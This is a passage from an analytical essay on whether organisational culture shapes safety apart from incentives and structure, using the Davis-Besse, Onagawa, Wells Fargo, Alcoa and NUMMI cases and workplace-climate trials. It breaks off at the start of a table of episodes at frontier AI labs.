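Davis-Besse shows how hard it can be to separate culture from incentives. In 2002, workers at the plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant. Acid deposits had been building up on the lid for years. Cleaning and inspecting it properly meant keeping the reactor shut for longer, so managers had a financial reason to regard the deposits as routine. After several refuelling stops, staff could have come to regard them as routine too, and would then have accepted them without being pressured.

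An investigator would need a period without production pressure to distinguish its effect from habit. If the reactor had been forced to stay shut for a month for an unrelated reason, a thorough inspection would have hardly reduced output. Staff who still left the deposits alone would have been acting from habit.

### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck three nuclear stations on Japan's north-east coast. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) ran Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, and Tohoku Electric Power Company ran Onagawa. Onagawa was closest to the epicentre but shut down safely, while reactors at Daiichi melted down.

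Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station*, call safety culture the root cause of the difference between Onagawa and Fukushima. They point out that the stations had similar reactors of similar age and the same regulatory regime, and argue that the companies differed in their attitude to danger. *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge*, an article in The Conversation, takes the same view. According to PreventionWeb's copy, Tohoku studied earthquakes and tsunamis elsewhere and kept improving its defences, whereas Tepco's recent assessment of the tsunami risk at Fukushima contained errors and badly underestimated it.

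The height of the sites mattered most. Tohoku had raised Onagawa to 14.8 metres above sea level, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. Tepco had built Daiichi's main reactors at about 10 metres. Both companies made these decisions around 40 years before the disaster, so the heights are evidence about the engineers of the 1960s and 1970s. Onagawa's height could still have protected it from that wave if a careless company had taken over the plant in 2010.

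The Mainichi Daily News' *Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (2012) credits the plant's survival to Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer who apparently was the only person on the project to push for building at 14.8 metres. Colleagues thought 12 metres was enough and derided his proposal as excessive, but he had the authority to prevail. He also had the cooling system designed to keep drawing water when the sea pulled back before a tsunami. If this account is right, the shared belief at Tohoku favoured the lower site, and the plant survived because a senior engineer overruled his colleagues. That would be an argument for giving such people authority, which is a matter of structure.

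One person probably does not deserve all the credit. Tohoku also had a committee of nine outside experts, who met from 1968 and considered tsunamis as far back as the year 869. They concluded that a site about 15 metres high would be enough. A company that asks outsiders to study tsunamis that old may well have a cautious culture. It may also just know its own coast, since Tohoku supplied electricity to the region where it built Onagawa, while Tepco's customers lived around Tokyo. Knowledge that a company's staff share and outsiders lack is culture on Crémer's definition, but it is different from valuing safety more.

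Luck also played a part. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. If the site had been built at 12 metres, it would have been about two metres under water. Water still flooded basement floors at one reactor, and the earthquake cut four of the plant's five external power lines.

In an abstract published by the American Nuclear Society, Onagawa's staff list the site's height first, along with the power line and the emergency generators that still worked. They also mention that the company had reinforced the reactors against earthquakes, updated its tsunami predictions and drilled operators for a loss of outside power. This work continued long after Hirai's decision, so it is better evidence of a lasting culture than the site's height, although the staff have an interest in describing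 it favorably.

Two other facts count against treating Tohoku as simply the good company and Tepco as the bad one. Tepco also owned Fukushima Daini, and Ryu and Meshkati credit "heroic efforts and improvisations" by its operators with bringing its damaged reactors to a safe shutdown. *Contesting Fukushima* notes that all of Japan's nuclear utilities, which must include Tohoku, had falsified repair and maintenance data.

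The regulator was weak. A commission set up by Japan's parliament found that the country's Nuclear Safety Commission had never been independent of the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argues that the accident was preventable, because Tepco and the regulator could have foreseen a tsunami of this size if they had followed international best practice. With a stricter regulator, both companies might have had to build on high ground or add defences, and any difference in their cultures would have mattered less. On the conditional view, one would expect a company's own beliefs to decide the outcome when the regulator is lax. But a comparison of two companies in one tsunami is too little evidence to show that beliefs decided it here.

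### What a better comparison would measure

In both the American and Japanese evidence, plants under the same regulator have very different safety records, but researchers have compared them without measuring both culture and the owner's structure and incentives. In a better study, researchers would repeatedly survey workers about what they expect of one another, and separately record rewards, training, maintenance budgets, executive pay, staffing and inspection hours. Comparing each plant with its own earlier record would then remove most of the effect of reactor design and location.

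Sales of plants offer the best opportunity to test whether culture has an independent effect on safety. If a company bought reactors from several utilities and ran them all by the same rules, researchers could repeat the BP comparison, but with a survey of workers before the sale. If the plants with more open norms still had fewer serious faults three years later, their present structure could not easily explain the gap. Differences in the condition of the equipment might also explain it, so engineers would have to assess the equipment at the time of sale.

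The study would also need about 650 annual observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.11 between culture scores and the next year's scrams, the size estimated above. With 63 sites, that means at least ten years of surveys.

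## Sales targets and culture at Wells Fargo

Serious accidents are too rare to show clearly how incentives affect them, but misconduct at the American bank Wells Fargo was so common that investigators could track it quarter by quarter. To meet sales goals, thousands of employees opened accounts or ordered cards for customers without their consent, sometimes by forging signatures.

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. The public, and even the bank's board, learned only then that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct since 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* gives the original estimate of up to 2.1 million unauthorized accounts. By 2018 the estimate had risen to 3.5 million (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Both figures are upper limits because they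 include suspicious-looking accounts that customers may have wanted.

In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay another $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Prosecutors held off on criminal charges for three years on condition that the bank kept cooperating. The bank had already paid more than $4 billion in fines and penalties since 2016, according to Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*. The Federal Reserve had capped the bank's size in 2018. It lifted the cap in 2025 and ended its enforcement action on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). This removed the last extra supervision resulting from the scandal, according to Schroeder's *La Fed met fin à la mesure d'exécution imposée à Wells Fargo*.

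### How a goal became a false account

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Leaders of its retail division, the Community Bank, set goals for the number of products sold and kept raising them until 2013. According to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), they called these "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank's independent directors produced the report with the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

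The division passed each goal down to regions, branches and individual bankers. Daily "Motivator" reports ranked managers against one another, and some senior managers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. In Los Angeles, each manager had to run past a line of district managers in costume to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. High sellers won promotion. Bankers who missed their goals could get a poor performance rating, and some lost their jobs.

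The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged eleven could earn $500. Over 63 working days, the extra $250 required 126 more sales, or about $2 a sale. Few people would forge a signature for $2, but more might do it to keep a job. Shearman & Sterling reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had left over sales misconduct and found that they often blamed pressure and goals but infrequently mentioned bonuses.

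A threat to someone's rating or job is largely a formal incentive, so it doesn't show that culture was the cause. But the public rankings worked partly by embarrassing people in front of their colleagues.

The goals became harder to meet honestly because each year's goal was an increase on the previous year's sales. Let d be the yearly growth in what customers want and g the yearly growth in the goal. If all sales are genuine at the start and bankers then meet every goal, the share of sales that customers don't want after t years is

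1 − [(1 + d) / (1 + g)]ᵗ.

If demand grows by 2 percent a year and goals grow by 5 percent, unwanted sales make up 3 percent of the total after one year, 11 percent after four and 21 percent after eight. Regional managers made a similar argument when they told the division's leaders that the baseline for new goals was full of "junk" accounts. One branch manager's teenage daughter, for example, had 24 accounts.

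Rankings also gave employees a reason to copy misconduct. When one branch reports false sales, honest branches fall in the rankings and come under more pressure. Improper sales techniques also spread as staff moved, much as misconduct spread among financial advisers after mergers. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards came with their accounts.

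Employees found ways around the bank's checks on quality. At one time a new account had to contain $100 before it counted as a sale, so some bankers moved the money from another of the customer's accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank's surveyors couldn't reach customers who might complain. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 numbers.

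### Bad employees or a bad plan?

Management at first blamed individuals. In May 2015 John Stumpf, the chief executive, wrote to a colleague that only about 1 percent of staff lost their jobs for "gaming the system", and added, "This is not systemic."

Allegations of misconduct per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and 2013. If the cause had been a small, fixed share of dishonest recruits, the rate should have stayed roughly level as staff turned over. The table gives figures from Wells Fargo's directors. An account counts as funded once the customer has put more than a trivial sum into it.

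| | Early figure | Worst figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 |
| New accounts that customers funded | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% |

Stumpf's 1 percent also counted only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, about 5 percent of staff would have been breaking the rules each year.

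In their report, the independent directors blamed a distorted sales culture and performance system, along with a decentralized structure that gave too much freedom to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank. They also accepted some blame themselves, for instance for not centralizing control of risk sooner. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) questions the directors' independence, calling the report in-house work and noting that the advisory firm ISS had recommended that shareholders vote against all four directors in charge of it. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report did not get at the root causes.

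Prosecutors, who had less reason to protect the board, reached a similar view of the division. The bank admitted to the Department of Justice that the Community Bank's top managers knew of the misconduct as early as 2002 and knew that sales goals and pressure were making it worse, but told the board that individuals were responsible.

Most of what the directors called "sales culture" consisted of goals, rankings and ratings, which are incentives and structure rather than culture.

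### Raising the target, and teaching ethics

From 2003, the Community Bank ran a sales campaign called Jump into January, which gave bankers higher daily targets every January. The campaign comes close to an experiment on incentives. Most of the bankers were working in the same branches as in December, so their beliefs can't have changed much. In every year from 2008, customers funded a smaller share of new accounts in January than in the average month. Customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas, so the campaign may not explain the whole difference.

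Wells Fargo tried to change employees' attitudes while keeping its sales goals. In 2002 it set up a task force on sales integrity, which introduced ethics training and adjusted some incentive plans. But an internal investigator found that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. A second project in 2011 and 2012 led mainly to more training and monitoring, although its leader had also recommended that the bank stop raising goals. Misconduct kept rising until late 2013.

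This result fits the reflection view. More training and monitoring can also uncover more cases, but they can't easily explain why customers were funding fewer accounts. It is less clear what would have happened if the training had changed what employees expected of one another, because nobody seems to have measured those expectations.

The improvement after 2013 is also weaker evidence than it looks in the table. The bank lowered its goals slightly for 2013 and again for 2014, though they were still unachievable. But the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in late 2013, and the bank began to count the funding of accounts towards ordinary bankers' bonuses. It also suspended its proactive search for offenders for a time that winter, which would have reduced dismissals even if employees' behavior had not changed.

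### Regions under the same plan

Los Angeles and Arizona had some of the highest numbers of suspected false accounts per employee. Both had managers known for applying extreme pressure. Arizona ranked last in the division for sales when Pam Conboy took over in 2007 and first within two years. Tolstedt held her up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods.

Low account quality seems to have followed one manager from region to region. While Shelley Freeman ran Los Angeles, customers there funded a smaller share of new accounts than in the division as a whole. After she moved to Florida in 2009, the share in Los Angeles was higher than the division's. By September 2012, Florida's share was 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for the division. Simulated funding doesn't explain the change in Los Angeles, because the pattern remained when the directors' consultants removed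 the suspect accounts.

Local management therefore made a difference under a common pay plan, but this is only weak evidence that culture has an independent effect. A manager who threatens people's jobs changes their incentives as well as the branch's norms. The goals differed too. West Coast leaders complained that the division expected them to sustain historically high growth, and many of Florida's branches had recently come from another bank, Wachovia.

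### Other banks with sales goals

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators in the 2016 settlement, reviewed sales practices at more than 40 banks after the scandal. It found about 20,000 accounts with missing consent or other problems, out of more than 500 million that the banks had opened over three years. The OCC's head, Joseph Otting, told Congress that fewer than half of these were potentially unauthorized, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reg Report's *Otting* (2018) puts the share at less than 20 percent, and The Economist's *Other American banks may have misbehaved as Wells Fargo did. Which ones?* puts the number at 10,000.

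Even the full 20,000 is only 4 in every 100,000 accounts, or fewer than 7,000 a year at all the banks together. Wells Fargo's consultants flagged about 1.5 million deposit accounts from May 2011 to July 2015 as possibly unauthorized, or about 360,000 a year. The counting methods differed, so the real gap could be much smaller.

Some of the other banks had similar incentives. Otting wrote that they gave employees credit for accounts that customers never used, or that employees had funded with money already at the bank. The similarity counts against the idea that such rules were enough to produce misconduct on Wells Fargo's scale. But the OCC did not name the banks or publish its findings, so outsiders can't compare how hard the goals were or what happened to bankers who missed them. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone*, a consultant briefed on the review said the OCC had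 sent banks 252 notices of problems to fix. The OCC attributed the unauthorized accounts to several causes, including short-term sales promotions and poor procedures for opening accounts.

A later case makes the OCC's finding of no "systemic issues" less reassuring. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined U.S. Bank $37.5 million because employees under pressure from sales goals had opened accounts without customers' permission, according to CBS News' *U.S. Bank fined for opening 'sham' accounts for customers*. State AG Report's *U.S. Bank Fined $37.5 Million for Allegedly Opening Accounts Without Consumers' Knowledge* dates the conduct to between 2010 and 2020. U.S. Bank was under OCC supervision throughout the OCC's review. The Bureau said U.S. Bank knew that sales pressure was leading to unauthorized accounts, Banking Dive reports.

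The comparison supports the idea that sales goals can cause this kind of misconduct more than it supports the idea that Wells Fargo's culture made it worse. Harder goals or weaker controls could also explain why Wells Fargo seems to have gone further than other banks.

### Why warnings had so little effect

In a 2004 e-mail to Stumpf, Tolstedt wrote that a bank that rewarded bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". That August an internal investigator reported that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating and were afraid of losing their jobs. The investigator recommended reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that dismissals had fallen at two other banks after they revised their incentive plans. The report reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and some of the Community Bank's managers, but Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that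 it went any higher.

Senior regional leaders later objected almost unanimously to the sales goals. Tolstedt made only small changes because she was afraid of losing sales, and her colleagues treated the complaints as bargaining for easier goals. When one regional head discussed the goals with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told the regional head to stop. In the reporting game, management fixes a fault once both engineers raise it, but speaking up together achieves little if the person who decides has a strong reason to refuse.

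The bank's structure protected Tolstedt. The Community Bank's risk and human resources managers answered mainly to her, and the chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade her. Hopkins criticizes this kind of arrangement in oil companies.

Culture may better explain the response of lawyers and executives at headquarters, who did not sell accounts themselves. Many believed that gaming cheated the bonus scheme but did not harm customers. Patricia Callahan, a senior executive, interpreted later reports in light of a 2002 case at a Colorado branch. She remembered young employees there gaming the bonus scheme without affecting customers, although some had issued debit cards without consent. Sales bonuses don't easily explain this belief. But those who held it also had limited authority over the Community Bank, and employment lawsuits over the dismissals cost the bank little.

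When Stumpf and Tolstedt learned in late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1 percent of its staff a year for sales misconduct, they took this as good news and concluded that nearly everyone else was behaving properly. The executive who set the sales goals found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low. But the chief risk officer and the head of human resources were alarmed when they heard the same figure in April 2014. Their alarm suggests that the reassuring interpretation came partly from executives' interest in defending the sales model, and not only from a belief shared across the bank. By early 2015 these two officers also thought things were improving, and management lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium three months before the Los Angeles City Attorney sued.

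It is less clear how often the bank punished people for complaining. One employee told senior executives in 2010 that "the noose around our necks" had tightened, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*. By April 2017, the directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. Only three of the 11 former employees they approached agreed to talk, and the bank's outside employment lawyers had identified eight files that raised concerns. Even without retaliation, an employee who refused to cheat could be penalized for missing a goal.

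### Did the habits outlast the goals?

Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals on 1 October 2016 and then tied bonuses to customer service. It had already replaced Tolstedt, and in 2016 it also moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to a central department. The directors' figures on allegations and dismissals end in early 2016, so they can't show whether old habits survived these changes.

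Wells Fargo's later troubles are only weak evidence that its culture caused harm independently of incentives and structure. In 2018 the bank was fined $1 billion over problems in auto lending and mortgages, according to American Banker, and the Federal Reserve's enforcement action lasted until 2026. This suggests that its controls were poor well beyond the branches. But the Federal Reserve was assessing governance and risk management, which are mostly structure, and a large bank can take years to rebuild its controls regardless of what its employees believe.

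A better test would compare branches after the sales goals ended in October 2016. If the branches with the most false accounts under the goals still had more than other branches afterward, local habits would be a likely explanation. Researchers would have to allow for differences in staff turnover and in how closely the bank monitored each branch.

### From false accounts to false inspections

The case is strong evidence that targets can overpower a company's stated values. In 2012 Wells Fargo promised in its statement of values to start with "what the customer needs", and that year customers left more than a fifth of new accounts unfunded. The case is weaker evidence that targets would overpower a norm employees really held, because a published statement doesn't show what they believed.

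The closest parallel in physical safety is work that managers count. Suppose a technician has time for 12 proper inspections in a shift and a target of 15. He can report that he missed the target, rush all 15 or invent three. If he expects a penalty for missing the target and nobody checks the work, the company may end up with perfect inspection records and less inspection than before it set the target. An extra check on quality may not help if the technician can falsify its result, as bankers did with simulated funding.

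The parallel is weaker for an engineer who notices an unexpected danger, because nobody has set a target for reporting such dangers. The harm can also be worse than at Wells Fargo, since a bank can refund a fee, but a false inspection record can hide a fault until it kills someone. Most of the unfunded accounts incurred no fees, which helped executives to regard the practice as minor.

Wells Fargo's directors found that positive headline results from staff surveys had helped to hide the problem and its effect on employees. Good answers to general questions about work are therefore poor evidence that staff can meet their targets honestly.

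## Safety turnarounds credited to culture change

Wells Fargo taught ethics but kept its sales goals, and misconduct kept rising. Advocates of culture change often cite a more successful case, the aluminium producer Alcoa under Paul O'Neill, its chief executive from 1987 to 1999. In an October 1987 speech to shareholders, *Safety will be an indicator that we're making progress*, O'Neill said he intended to make Alcoa the safest company in America and "go for zero injuries". He also said its safety record was already better than the general workforce's, even though its employees handled metal at 1,500 degrees.

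### How far Alcoa's injury rate fell

Alcoa's main measure was the number of injuries that kept an employee off work for at least a day, per 200,000 hours worked (Alcoa, 2003), which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The rate was 1.86 in June 1987, when the American average was 5.0, according to figures O'Neill gave in Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013). It fell to 0.23 over his tenure, according to EHS Today's *NSC 2013 O'Neill Exemplifies Safety Leadership* (2013), and was about 0.08 by September 2013. On a chart O'Neill showed in 2001, the rate was 0.14 that February (ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety*, 2001), though this figure may cover only a month or two.

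Alcoa's lost-workday rate fell from 1.86 to 0.23, a drop of 88 percent, or about 15 percent a year for 13 years. The national trend can't explain this drop. *Occupational Injury and Illness Rates* (1998) shows that American employers reported 7.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 1983, 8.9 in 1992 and 7.4 in 1996. Those figures include cases without lost workdays, so only their direction is comparable with Alcoa's.

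Alcoa's record stands out less against other well-run companies. The Conference Board (2003), a business research group, surveyed leading American companies and found that their lost-time cases fell by an average of more than 40 percent between 1999 and 2002. That is about 16 percent a year, as fast as Alcoa's average under O'Neill. Alcoa kept up this pace for much longer, but companies could evidently cut lost-time cases this quickly without O'Neill.

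The chart from 2001 also begins in 1987, so it doesn't show whether Alcoa's rate was already falling when he arrived.

### What O'Neill did

O'Neill tried to change culture through the speech and by repeating to managers and workers that people should never be hurt at work. Most of his other acts changed information, authority or consequences.

O'Neill set a goal of zero injuries for each of Alcoa's 342 facilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024), and managers found they had to understand and tightly control the manufacturing process to meet it. Alcoa displayed the names of injured employees. When its lawyer warned that this would invite lawsuits, O'Neill promised to pay any damages himself, and he later said nobody ever sued. Popular accounts add that he had managers report injuries to him quickly, paid to fix hazards, and fired a senior manager who had not reported harm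 to workers. Performance Magazine also mentions a profit-sharing plan.

These acts plausibly worked by changing what people expected of one another, as the dismissals at Shell's Korean shipyard may have done. Culture would then be part of how O'Neill's decisions affected the injury rate. But this would not show that a chief executive could get the same result with the speech alone.

Alcoa's lost-workday rate kept falling after O'Neill left, from 0.23 to about 0.08 in 13 years, or roughly 8 percent a year. This isn't good evidence that the new habits could sustain themselves, because his successors kept up the reporting and the scrutiny. In 2003 Alain Belda, then chief executive, called the rate part of "the dashboard that we watch every day", and Alcoa began publishing it on its website in real time.

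### Reasons for caution

Most of the Alcoa story comes from people who took part in it. O'Neill told it often, including in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017). Bill O'Rourke, who worked with him on the safety overhaul and spent more than 35 years at Alcoa, tells it in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012). At least one earlier account is by outsiders. A 1991 case study by Kim Clark and Joshua Margolis, listed by Harvard Business School, describes a large Alcoa plant that had made good progress in reducing injuries but was struggling to decide what to do next. So the improvement was recorded before Alcoa became famous for it.

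When the chief executive closely watches the lost-workday rate, managers have a reason to hide injuries. Dismissing someone for not reporting harm would counter this only if other managers thought headquarters would find out. Managers can also lower the rate legitimately without preventing any injuries, because an employee who hurts a hand and comes in the next day to do paperwork has lost no workday. At the companies in the Conference Board's survey, lost-time cases fell by more than 40 percent, but recordable injuries fell by only 23 percent. Giving injured staff light duties may explain part of that gap.

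Closing or selling dangerous plants would reduce the rate too. Suppose half of a company's employees work in smelters with a rate of 3 and half in lighter plants with a rate of 1, for an average of 2. If the company sells half its smelting business, the average falls to 1.67, although nobody is safer. Sales and closures could explain Alcoa's whole improvement only if the plants it kept had a 1987 rate of about one-eighth of the company's average, which is hard to believe.

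BP's executives misread a falling injury rate as a sign that their refineries were safe from explosions. Alcoa's injury rate, which counts lost workdays, is also a poor measure of the risk of major accidents, though tighter control of the manufacturing process may have removed some causes of those accidents as well.

### The same workers under Toyota

Alcoa's workforce changed over 13 years along with everything else, but NUMMI, the car plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors (GM) reopened with Toyota in 1984, kept much of its old workforce. GM had closed the plant in 1982, when it was among the company's worst for productivity, quality and labour relations. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997), in *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, report that the new venture rehired almost every laid-off worker who applied, after the union threatened to take refusals to arbitration. When production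 began, 99 percent of the production workers and 75 percent of the skilled tradespeople had worked there under GM. The building was much the same apart from a new stamping plant, and the equipment was less advanced than in GM's newer factories.

Toyota ran the plant from day to day, and it changed a great deal.

| | GM-Fremont or a typical American car plant | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the line | Workers may not stop it | Workers pull a cord, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem within 60 seconds |
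| Job classifications in the skilled trades | 18 | 2 |
| Training for new production workers | 40 hours in the first year, at best | More than 250 hours in the first six months |
| Who designs each task | Methods engineers | Team leaders and team members |
| Protection from layoffs | Weaker | The company must first cut managers' pay and bring contracted work back in-house |

NUMMI also abolished time clocks, according to AME, a manufacturing association. It soon reached world-class levels of productivity and quality.

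The same people therefore behaved very differently under new management, which makes it hard to blame the old plant's record on the kind of people GM had hired. The change is much weaker evidence that culture matters independently of structure, because nearly every row of the table concerns structure. Incentives changed too. Adler and colleagues write that the policies gave workers more job security and better chances of promotion than they had at Fremont. The workers had also seen the plant close two years earlier, so they had a strong reason to make the new one succeed. The reflection view predicts that workers would behave differently after such changes in structure and incentives.

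Whether the structure worked still depended partly on what managers and workers expected of each other. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled "heavy arguments" among managers over whether to install the cord, because they wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest. Many workers at first doubted the promise of job security. If managers had punished the first people to pull the cord, the same rules might have achieved much less.

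Five researchers began working on the plant's assembly line in October 1989 for *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that treats what happened there as a change of culture. Against the Current, a socialist magazine, instead called the system "management-by-stress" in 1989 and argued that stress drove it.

The plant's safety record gives the critics some support. In 1993 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to ergonomics (the physical strain of the work) while introducing a new model. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) describes the episode. Workers can pull a cord when a door doesn't fit, but a repeated movement may injure a shoulder too gradually for them to notice a moment to pull it. NUMMI managed the strain better when it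 introduced another model two years later. The paper concludes that involving employees does not remove every conflict of interest between them and management, but that managers may find it worthwhile to improve safety when workers also have a strong voice and regulators are strong. This is close to the conditional view, with worker voice and regulation as two of the conditions.

GM had joined the venture to learn Toyota's methods but had difficulty reproducing them in its other plants, perhaps because the methods depended on relational contracts. At the start, Toyota's own managers weren't sure which of their policies explained their success in Japan, or which would work in California.

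### Changing what supervisors talk about

In a randomized trial, researchers can change one thing and leave pay and reporting lines alone. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran such a trial at a company that built steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. Its 364 manufacturing workers worked in 26 teams, each with a supervisor. The researchers randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. They made one exception, swapping the team of a supervisor near retirement who refused to take part.

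Callers phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times. They asked each worker about the last conversation with the supervisor, and how much importance the supervisor had seemed to place on safety, speed and teamwork during it. A graduate student then showed each supervisor in the feedback group a bar chart of the team's answers, and the supervisor chose targets for the next round. Each supervisor had two of these sessions, six weeks apart, lasting 30 to 45 minutes each.

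The table gives average scores six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Workers answered questionnaires on a five-point scale. Two outside consultants, who didn't know which teams had received feedback, scored each team's protection against hazards out of ten.

| | Feedback: before | Feedback: after | No feedback: before | No feedback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
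| Workers' own safe behaviour | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Workload | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Safety audit | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

Safety climate rose by 0.51 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) more in the teams whose supervisors received feedback. By itself this shows little about beliefs because, as in other climate surveys, workers may just have been describing what they saw, such as a supervisor who had started to insist on protective equipment. The audits are more persuasive. The consultants scored only hazards that the teams could control themselves, and these scores improved by nearly two points more in the feedback teams.

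Formal incentives are an unlikely explanation. The supervisors' boss announced the project to both groups, and only the research team saw the individual results. The earlier *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) gave supervisors' scores to their section managers as well, so any improvement there could have come from a wish to please the boss. But supervisors have power over their teams, and workers may have inferred that their supervisor would now reward care more and speed less. The trial changed an informal incentive while the formal ones stayed the same, which is about as close to changing culture alone as anyone is likely to get in a working factory.

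The paper gives the feedback group's average starting score for teamwork messages as 0.77, on a scale whose lowest answer is 1, so at least one figure or description must be wrong. Zohar and Polachek don't report whether output fell, although workers said their supervisors now talked much less about speed. If output did fall, management might not have tolerated the change for long.

They also didn't count injuries, and a company this size would have had too few to show an effect. At Alcoa's 1987 rate, 364 workers would suffer about seven lost-workday injuries a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a programme had halved injuries, researchers would need about 2,500 workers in each group for a year, and more if teammates face the same hazards. Few studies of any size have tested ways of improving safety climate. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted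 intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) counted only a handful, most of which tried to change how supervisors dealt with employees.

### Respect at Turkish head offices

A much larger trial, reported in *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations* (Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter, 2021), tested whether training can improve how colleagues treat one another. It included more than 3,000 head-office employees at 20 large companies in Turkey, ten of which were randomly chosen to receive the training first. About 40 percent of the participants at those ten companies attended the training.

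The training consisted of five online sessions of about two hours each, followed by eight weeks in which groups of employees designed projects to improve communication. The sessions encouraged respectful language, understanding other people's views and relying on colleagues. Employees played executives and members of one another's families, and in one exercise they fell backwards and trusted a colleague to catch them. The training did not change anyone's pay or position.

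Between November 2020 and June 2021, about 5 percent of employees quit at the companies without training, and the quit rate was two percentage points lower at the trained companies. In a game played for money, employees at the trained companies spent 12 percent less on sabotaging a colleague's score. Their workplace satisfaction was also 0.27 standard deviations higher. But the researchers detected no clear effect on the two survey measures closest to culture, which asked how colleagues behaved and what colleagues thought was acceptable.

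Even these results are doubtful. Researchers assigned the companies to the two groups after a first round of surveys in 2019, but the pandemic delayed the training by about a year, and many more employees joined the study in the meantime. *Robustness Reproducibility of "Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations"* (Hallman, Johannesson and Kujansuu, 2024) repeated the main analysis without the employees who joined late.

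| Estimated effect of the training | Everyone | Without late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting | −2.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Index of considerate behaviour | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Index of workplace climate | +0.20 | +0.04 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant, partly because removing the late joiners cut the sample by at least half. But a smaller sample doesn't explain why the effects on the two indices shrank by three-quarters or more. The late joiners at the trained companies were younger than those at the other companies, had fewer children and scored higher on a test of reading emotions. Alan and colleagues controlled for these differences, but not for any they hadn't measured. If friendlier people were more likely to sign up at companies where training was about to begin, those companies would look friendlier afterwards even if the training did nothing.

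Hallman and colleagues worked from processed data and advise caution about their results. Still, the trial provides weak evidence that training can change a workplace's climate, though it did not measure safety.

### How long did the effects last?

Only the two trials left pay and formal structure unchanged. O'Neill and Toyota got larger improvements that lasted for years, but they did so by changing consequences, information and authority. Nobody followed the trials for long enough to find out whether culture needs structural support to last. The Turkish researchers surveyed employees soon after the training. They also found fewer departures over the following five months, but that estimate included the late joiners.

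Zohar and Polachek's result is the stronger challenge to the reflection view, which predicts that new habits wear off if the incentives stay the same. In casual conversations afterwards, some participants gave the researchers the impression that the change had lasted. The researchers had planned to measure it again a year after the project ended, but had to cancel when the company changed owners.

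## What episodes at frontier AI labs show

Outsiders can't run a trial like Zohar and Polachek's inside a frontier AI lab, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, so they have to learn from events there. Four episodes come closest to natural experiments because some conditions stayed roughly the same while others changed, but culture was never the only condition that changed.

| Episode | Roughly constant | What changed | What happened | Main confound |
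|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023 | Staff and the board's legal powers | The board dismissed the chief executive | He returned within five days | Staff were loyal to him but also had shares to sell |
| Anthropic's separation from OpenAI, from 2021 | Technology, rivals, need for money | Founders, governance, hiring | Some costly caution, but a dropped promise to pause | Beliefs and structure changed together |
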